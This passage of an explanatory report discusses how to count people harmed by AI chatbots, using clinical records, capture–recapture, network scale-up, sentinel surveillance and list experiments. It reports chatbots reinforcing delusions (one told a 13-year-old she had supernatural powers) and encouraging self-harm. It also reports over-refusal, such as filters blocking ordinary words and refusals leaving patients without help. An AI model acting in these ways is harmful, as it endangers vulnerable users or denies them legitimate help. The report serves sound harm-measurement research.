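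The Danish notes mention chatbots for only one patient in 430, although surveys suggest that a large minority of people use them for mental-health support. If 5 per cent of the patients (about 2,700 people) had used one during the period, the notes would have mentioned it for fewer than one in 20 of them. Clinicians had no instructions to ask about chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that the study shows "only" the "tip of the iceberg".

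It is therefore impossible to say what share of patients who used chatbots came to harm. Dividing the 38 cases by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30 per cent, which is probably much too high, because clinicians are more likely to record chatbot use that seems worrying. Dividing by the hypothetical 2,700 gives 1.4 per cent, which would be too low if many harmed users never mentioned the chatbot. Danish notes describing apparent harm became more frequent over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff learning to look out for such harm.

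Asking patients whether they use a chatbot may not be enough. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a British emergency department confused, sleepless and hearing voices. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. If her parents hadn't looked, her doctors might have treated the delusions without knowing that a chatbot had been encouraging them.

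### Why the records cannot show cause

Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the chatbot. As in the lawsuits, long conversations can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause, and the notes would look much the same either way. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

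In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose notes mentioned only harmless use. This may be because people are easier to mislead before they have learned to recognise their symptoms. However, clinicians also take a fuller history when a patient first becomes psychotic, and worried relatives are more likely to bring in a phone, so clinicians may record chatbot use more often at that stage. The raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in only 3.

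A trial that randomly assigned people to different chatbots could show whether the chatbots caused harm, but detecting rare harms requires a very large trial. If one version harmed 1 user in 1,000 and another harmed 2, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Among people at much higher risk, with rates of 20 and 40 in 1,000, about 1,100 in each group would be enough, but researchers would be most reluctant to expose these people to the worse version.

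Trials have been much smaller. Reiter complains in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most of them use people pretending to be patients, and describes one exception, in which 100 real patients talked to a Google system before a medical appointment. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, though they stepped in with safety information or a minor correction in three cases. Even with no serious problems in 100 conversations, the true rate of such problems could be as high as 3 or 4 per cent. These patients also had a doctor watching, unlike people who use a chatbot alone.

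### People whom interviewers and clinicians miss

Memory distorts survey answers in both directions. People forget minor events and remember memorable ones as more recent than they were, so they may report something from 18 months ago as happening in "the past year". The American crime survey reduces the second error by interviewing the same households repeatedly and checking each answer against the previous one. A one-off survey about chatbots can't do this, and a gradual harm such as losing touch with friends has no date to check.

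Shame can keep people silent even in an anonymous survey. Some of the young people whom UNICEF's researchers interviewed at length had never told anyone about the abuse before. Others may not have told the interviewer either. The setting can also discourage disclosure, because a household survey takes place where the child lives, and in 14 per cent of the cases in the nine countries the child had first met the abuser at home.

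Survey samples also leave some people out from the start. UNICEF's covers only children who use the internet, although someone can make a fake image of a child who has never been online. Household surveys generally omit people in hospitals, prisons and hostels, where severe mental illness is more common. Psychiatric records include many people who are too ill to answer a survey, but only if they reached a clinic. A user who became deluded and avoided doctors appears in neither the surveys nor the records.

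Surveys can't include people who have died, and those people's medical records mention a chatbot only if somebody knew they had used one. Coroners could learn more by checking the devices of everyone who died by suicide in one district over a year, whether or not the family suspected a chatbot was involved. This would show how many had confided in a chatbot, and whether it had encouraged suicide, tried to get them help or refused to discuss the subject. To judge whether the chatbot had made a difference, researchers would still need similar information about people in comparable distress who survived.

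## Statistical methods for people whom no source reaches

Researchers who study drug users, trafficked children and war deaths have developed ways to estimate how many people appear in neither surveys nor records. Nobody appears to have used the two best-known methods, capture–recapture and network scale-up, to count people harmed by AI, so the case for trying them depends on how well they have worked in other fields.

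### Capture–recapture

Suppose that a helpline has a list of 200 people harmed by chatbots, a group of hospitals has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The helpline has heard from 30 of the hospitals' 150 patients, or one in five. If it has also heard from one in five of everybody harmed, its 200 callers imply a total of 1,000. Biologists use the same formula to count fish:

total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both lists

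The two lists contain 320 different people, so 680 are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, and that researchers can tell when two records describe the same person. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) came close to meeting both conditions in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths*, where they counted people killed by American police in 2015. They compared a list The Guardian had built from news reports with official data from death certificates.

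| | In the official data | Not in the official data |
|---|---|---|
| On The Guardian's list | 487 | 599 |
| Not on The Guardian's list | 36 | 44 (estimated) |

The estimate of 44 is 599 × 36 ÷ 487, which brings the total to 1,166. The total rose only to 1,233 when the researchers allowed for the strongest link between the lists that they thought plausible. The official data missed more than half of the deaths, but they were useful because they came from a different process and included cases that The Guardian had missed.

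A second newspaper's list would have been much less useful because, as Feldman and colleagues note, the databases of police killings built from news reports contain nearly identical cases. If two such lists had 1,086 names each and 1,080 in common, the formula would give a total of 1,092. That is the number of different names on the two lists, so the result would imply that they had missed nobody, although the death certificates show that The Guardian missed at least 36 people.

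AI incident databases have the same weakness. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people, the press covers 100 of them, and each database picks up 60 of those 100 at random. About 36 people will be in both, and the formula will give 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100. That is a good estimate of the number of victims in the news, but it leaves out the 900 who had no chance of entering either database.

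The two databases held six and three individual American cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025. If two cases appeared in both, the formula would give a total of nine. The framework paper roughly estimates, from OpenAI's published rates, that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million American conversations that year. This is probably much too high, since its failure rates come from tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and many of the bad replies may have harmed nobody. But even if only one in a thousand of those conversations did harm, there would be 4,000 cases.

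An official list can also depend on the press. *Using Crowd-Sourced Data to Explore Police-Related-Deaths in the United States (2000–2017)* reports that 39 per cent of the state coordinators who recorded deaths for a federal programme relied entirely on internet news searches. A regulator's register of AI harms would add little to the existing databases if it were compiled this way.

Failing to match records of the same person raises the estimate. If researchers recognise only 20 of the 30 people known to both the helpline and the hospitals, they will estimate 1,500 victims instead of 1,000. Feldman and colleagues couldn't find death records for 95 of The Guardian's cases, and assumed that the official data had classified those deaths correctly at the same rate as the others. If they had counted all 95 as missing from the official data, the formula would have given about 1,279 deaths instead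 of 1,166.

Chatbot harms would be harder to match than deaths. A company has an account name, a hospital has a patient's full name, and a helpline may have only a first name or none. Even the incident databases need work before anyone can compare them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the three main databases without removing incidents that appeared in more than one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links new reports to incidents already on record, which might help match news stories but not anonymous callers.

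### Adding a third list

A third list lets researchers measure how strongly the other two overlap. In the invented example below, incident databases A and B each contain 50 people, with 25 people in both, so the two-list formula gives a total of 100. A helpline has a third list, of 100 people.

| | In both A and B | Only in A | Only in B | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the helpline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
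| Did not call | 20 | 20 | 20 | Unknown |

Researchers can see how many callers both databases missed, so they can calculate an odds ratio for the callers, which would be 1 if the databases were independent. Here it is (5 × 85) ÷ (5 × 5) = 17. If the ratio is the same among people who didn't call, the number of people on none of the lists is 17 × 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 340. Adding the 160 people on at least one list gives a total of 500, five times the two-list estimate.

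The lists can't show whether the ratio is the same for people who didn't call. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, explain that every version of the method needs an assumption connecting the people on no list to those on at least one, and that this assumption can never be tested with the data. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to AI agents' logs and found that it could fail badly without any sign of failure in the result.

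Estimates can also depend on the choice of statistical model. The British government estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in the country in 2013, when the lists contained 2,744. Silverman, who had produced the estimate, found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. Binette and Steorts found that a very slight change to one setting raised the upper limit of the estimate from 15,000 to 30,000.

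Binette and Steorts also tested the method on a population of known size, by treating everyone on one list as the whole population and estimating its size from the other lists. The four models' estimates were typically 16 to 41 per cent too low. Everyone in this test was on at least one list, so the error could be larger for people who avoid every organisation.

For chatbots, the best lists would come from organisations that learn of cases in different ways, such as a helpline, a hospital and the developer's reviewers. All three would also have to start recording harm from refusals, or the method would correct only the count of harm from missing guardrails.

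### Repeat reports of the same event

Liu and colleagues, who used repeat reports to separate how often trees fall in New York from how readily residents report them, start the clock at the first report of a problem:

reporting rate = number of further reports ÷ days from first report to inspection

Suppose that 50 fallen trees in one district receive 100 further reports over a combined 500 days. The rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day, so the first report of a newly fallen tree comes after five days on average. If reports arrive independently at that rate, a tree that lies for ten days has a 14 per cent chance of receiving no report. In a district where the rate is a tenth as high, the chance is 82 per cent.

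Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Root damage to pavements or sewers, which is harder to see, went unreported for 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. In Chicago, residents reported open fire hydrants fastest.

The method suits events that several people can see independently. If X recorded how quickly other users reported one of Grok's public pictures after the first complaint, it could estimate how many similar pictures nobody reports. A developer could do the same with a fault that blocks many people's requests, such as the filter that rejected the word "headshot". Liu and colleagues also suggest using the method for software bugs, but say that it doesn't easily handle private incidents such as food poisoning,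 where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Conversations with a chatbot are usually even more private.

Developers could therefore use repeat reports to correct the count of over-refusals more easily than the count of private harms, which would bias any comparison between the two. An organised campaign would also mislead developers, because coordinated reports would make people in general seem more willing to report than they are.

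### Asking about other people

After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, researchers asked residents how many people they knew who had died in it. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace the network scale-up method to that survey. It assumes that a hidden group makes up the same share of respondents' acquaintances as it does of the population:

size of group = population × members of the group whom respondents know ÷ all the people whom respondents know

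Few people can say how many people they know, so interviewers ask how many they know in groups whose size is on record. If one person in 100 is a teacher and a respondent knows three teachers, she probably knows about 300 people. Real surveys combine several such groups.

Suppose researchers survey 2,000 people in a country of 10 million, and each knows 300 others. The respondents have 600,000 acquaintances in total, counting a person once for each respondent who knows them. If they report 12 who became deluded during long conversations with a chatbot, the estimate is 10,000,000 × 12 ÷ 600,000 = 200 people. The estimate could range from roughly 90 to 310 through chance alone.

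This method can count people who have died or are too ill to answer. It could also count some third parties who don't know what has happened to them. When a fake nude picture of a girl circulates at her school, she may not know about it, but her classmates could tell an interviewer.

The biggest weakness is that people don't know everything about their acquaintances. Laga and colleagues cite a study in which people with HIV said only 49 per cent of their relatives knew of the diagnosis. If one acquaintance in four would know about a chatbot delusion, the estimate of 200 becomes 800, and if one in 20 would know, it becomes 4,000. The same answers could come from a small group whom everybody notices or a large group whom few people notice, so this method also depends on an unknown reporting rate. People who have withdrawn from their friends also have fewer acquaintances to mention them. Harm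 from refusals would be especially hard to count, because people seldom tell friends that a chatbot wouldn't answer a question.

The nearest precedent concerns children whom adults force to appear in sexual pictures and livestreams. Nyarko-Agyei, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *A Partially Pooled NSUM Model*, surveyed 3,600 households in the Philippines, where preliminary interviews had suggested that neighbours often know about such abuse. They estimated 5,042 victims in 150 municipalities, with a range of 1,998 to 11,810. Trafficking of this kind is almost entirely a family crime there, yet 77 per cent of respondents who knew a trafficker reported no victims. The researchers filled such gaps with averages from case files or household sizes, but they couldn't correct for people who knew of a case and mentioned nobody.

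Tests of a related method have given mixed results. *Estimating death rates in complex humanitarian emergencies using the network survival method* (Breen, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used reports from people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo about deaths among their relatives and neighbours. It estimated 0.44 deaths per 10,000 people per day, while a standard household survey gave 0.81, and it couldn't determine which was closer to the truth. An earlier study in Brazil, which it cites, closely matched the official death records.

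### Reaching people through their friends and at clinics

In respondent-driven sampling, members of a hidden group recruit each other. Researchers begin with a few people, called seeds, and give them numbered coupons to pass on. *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations* puts the usual limit at three to five recruits per participant. Each recruit answers the questions, is paid, and gets coupons in turn. People with many contacts in the group are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give their answers less weight.

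Researchers have used respondent-driven sampling to reach survivors of sexual violence in the Congo, as *A quantitative assessment of termination of sexual violence-related pregnancies* describes. But *Respondent Driven Sampling* compared a sample with the whole population it came from and found that the sample included too few younger men, mainly because recruiters had offered them fewer coupons.

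The method describes the people in a group but doesn't count them. To count them, researchers can combine it with capture–recapture and create the lists themselves. *Limited awareness of HIV Status hinders uptake of treatment* describes a study in South Sudan of women who sold sex and girls who were sexually exploited. The researchers handed out keychains and bangles at different times, then used the recipients of each item and the people in their survey as three lists.

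People who inject drugs often know others who do, so respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, could show what they did after a chatbot refused to explain how to use a wheel filter. It would work badly for isolated people who depend on a chatbot, because they may not know anyone like themselves. The Human Line Project could supply the first participants, but they might recruit only people already connected to the project.

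Sentinel surveillance, which doesn't rely on social contacts, has staff at a fixed set of clinics, schools or helplines ask everyone who comes in the same questions, year after year. Health authorities have long tracked influenza this way through selected doctors' practices. The staff in the Danish psychiatric study had no instructions to ask about chatbots, but a sentinel clinic could ask every patient whether a chatbot's answer had harmed them, helped them or led them to stop a medicine, and whether a refusal had left them without help. This would count both kinds of error by the same procedure, and changes in the counts over time would depend less on how alert the staff had become. The counts would still miss people who never seek care.

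### Asking about shameful events

Some people know what happened to them but won't tell an interviewer. A list experiment lets them answer without admitting it. Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random and show one group four harmless statements, such as "I moved house last year". The other group sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I hurt myself after talking to a chatbot". Everyone says only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.86, the sensitive statement is true of about 6 per cent of respondents.

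In one form of randomised response, the respondent privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal any one person's true answer. If 53 per cent say "yes", the coin accounts for 50 points and the other 3 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is 6 per cent. Laga and colleagues describe a study that used a version of this method to ask people how many sex workers they knew, and found them much more willing to answer truthfully.

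Both methods are much less precise than a direct question. With 2,000 respondents and a true share of 6 per cent, a direct question has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, if everyone is honest. The margin is about 4 points for the coin method and could be about 9 for a list experiment, which is more than the share itself. Both methods therefore suit fairly common experiences, such as not getting an answer to an embarrassing medical question, better than rare injuries.

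### Is this guardrail too strict?

These methods, and the bounds and classifier corrections described earlier, are most useful together. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot refuses to give schedules for coming off prescribed drugs. For a year, the developer randomly assigns half of its users to this rule and half to a looser one. People report harms to the developer, and sentinel clinics that treat 5 per cent of the users look for patients harmed by an answer or a refusal.

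| | Harmed by answers under the looser rule | Harmed by refusals under the existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the developer | 12 | 6 |
| Assumed reporting rate | 2–10% | 0.5–3% |
| People harmed, judging by reports | 120–600 | 200–1,200 |
| Cases at the clinics | 10 | 5 |
| Assumed share of cases that clinicians recognise | 25–100% | 10–100% |
| People harmed, judging by clinics | 200–800 | 100–1,000 |
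| Range that fits both sources | 200–600 | 200–1,000 |

If the assumptions are right, only values in the overlap between the ranges remain possible, as with Manski's three doctors. If the ranges hadn't overlapped, at least one assumption would have been wrong. The real uncertainty is wider than the overlap, because with so few cases chance also affects the results.

Whether the rule is too strict also depends on how bad each harm is, which a severity weight expresses as a number. If the average harm from an answer (perhaps a seizure) is three times as bad as the average harm from a refusal (perhaps a month of needless side effects), the harm from an answer gets a weight of three.

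| Harmed by answers | Harmed by refusals | Too strict if the harms are equally bad? | Too strict if harm from answers is three times as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 600 | 200 | No | No |

Across the whole interval, the number of people harmed by refusals ranges from a third of the number harmed by answers to five times that number. The developer should keep the rule if it gives a harm from an answer more than five times the weight of a harm from a refusal, and loosen the rule if it gives it less than a third of the weight. Between those limits, the evidence doesn't settle which to do.

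Small annoyances can change the result. Suppose refusals also inconvenienced 20,000 people who soon found the information elsewhere. If each inconvenience is a hundredth as bad as the average harm from a refusal, together they equal 200 more people harmed, and the limits become two thirds and six. If each is a twentieth as bad, they equal 1,000 more people harmed, and the limits become two and ten. In the second case, the rule would be too strict throughout the interval if the two kinds of serious harm were equally bad. Some philosophers would reject adding harms this way, because they think no number of small annoyances can outweigh a grave injury.

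The developer shouldn't set the weights alone, because it profits from users who get what they ask for. A regulator isn't neutral either, since the public is more likely to blame it for a death after a bad answer than for a refusal nobody heard about. People who have suffered one of the harms know how bad it was, but may never have experienced the other. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage done by different illnesses, bases its weights on surveys in which members of the public judge which of two people is healthier. A randomly chosen panel could make similar comparisons between chatbot harms after hearing from people harmed in each way. It should set the weights before anyone sees the counts, so that nobody can choose weights that produce a preferred answer.

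More data would help most where the assumptions are loosest. The upper limit of 1,000 people harmed by refusals comes from assuming that clinicians might recognise only one case in ten. If routine questions ensured that they recognised at least one in four, the limit would fall to 400, and any weight above two would justify keeping the rule.
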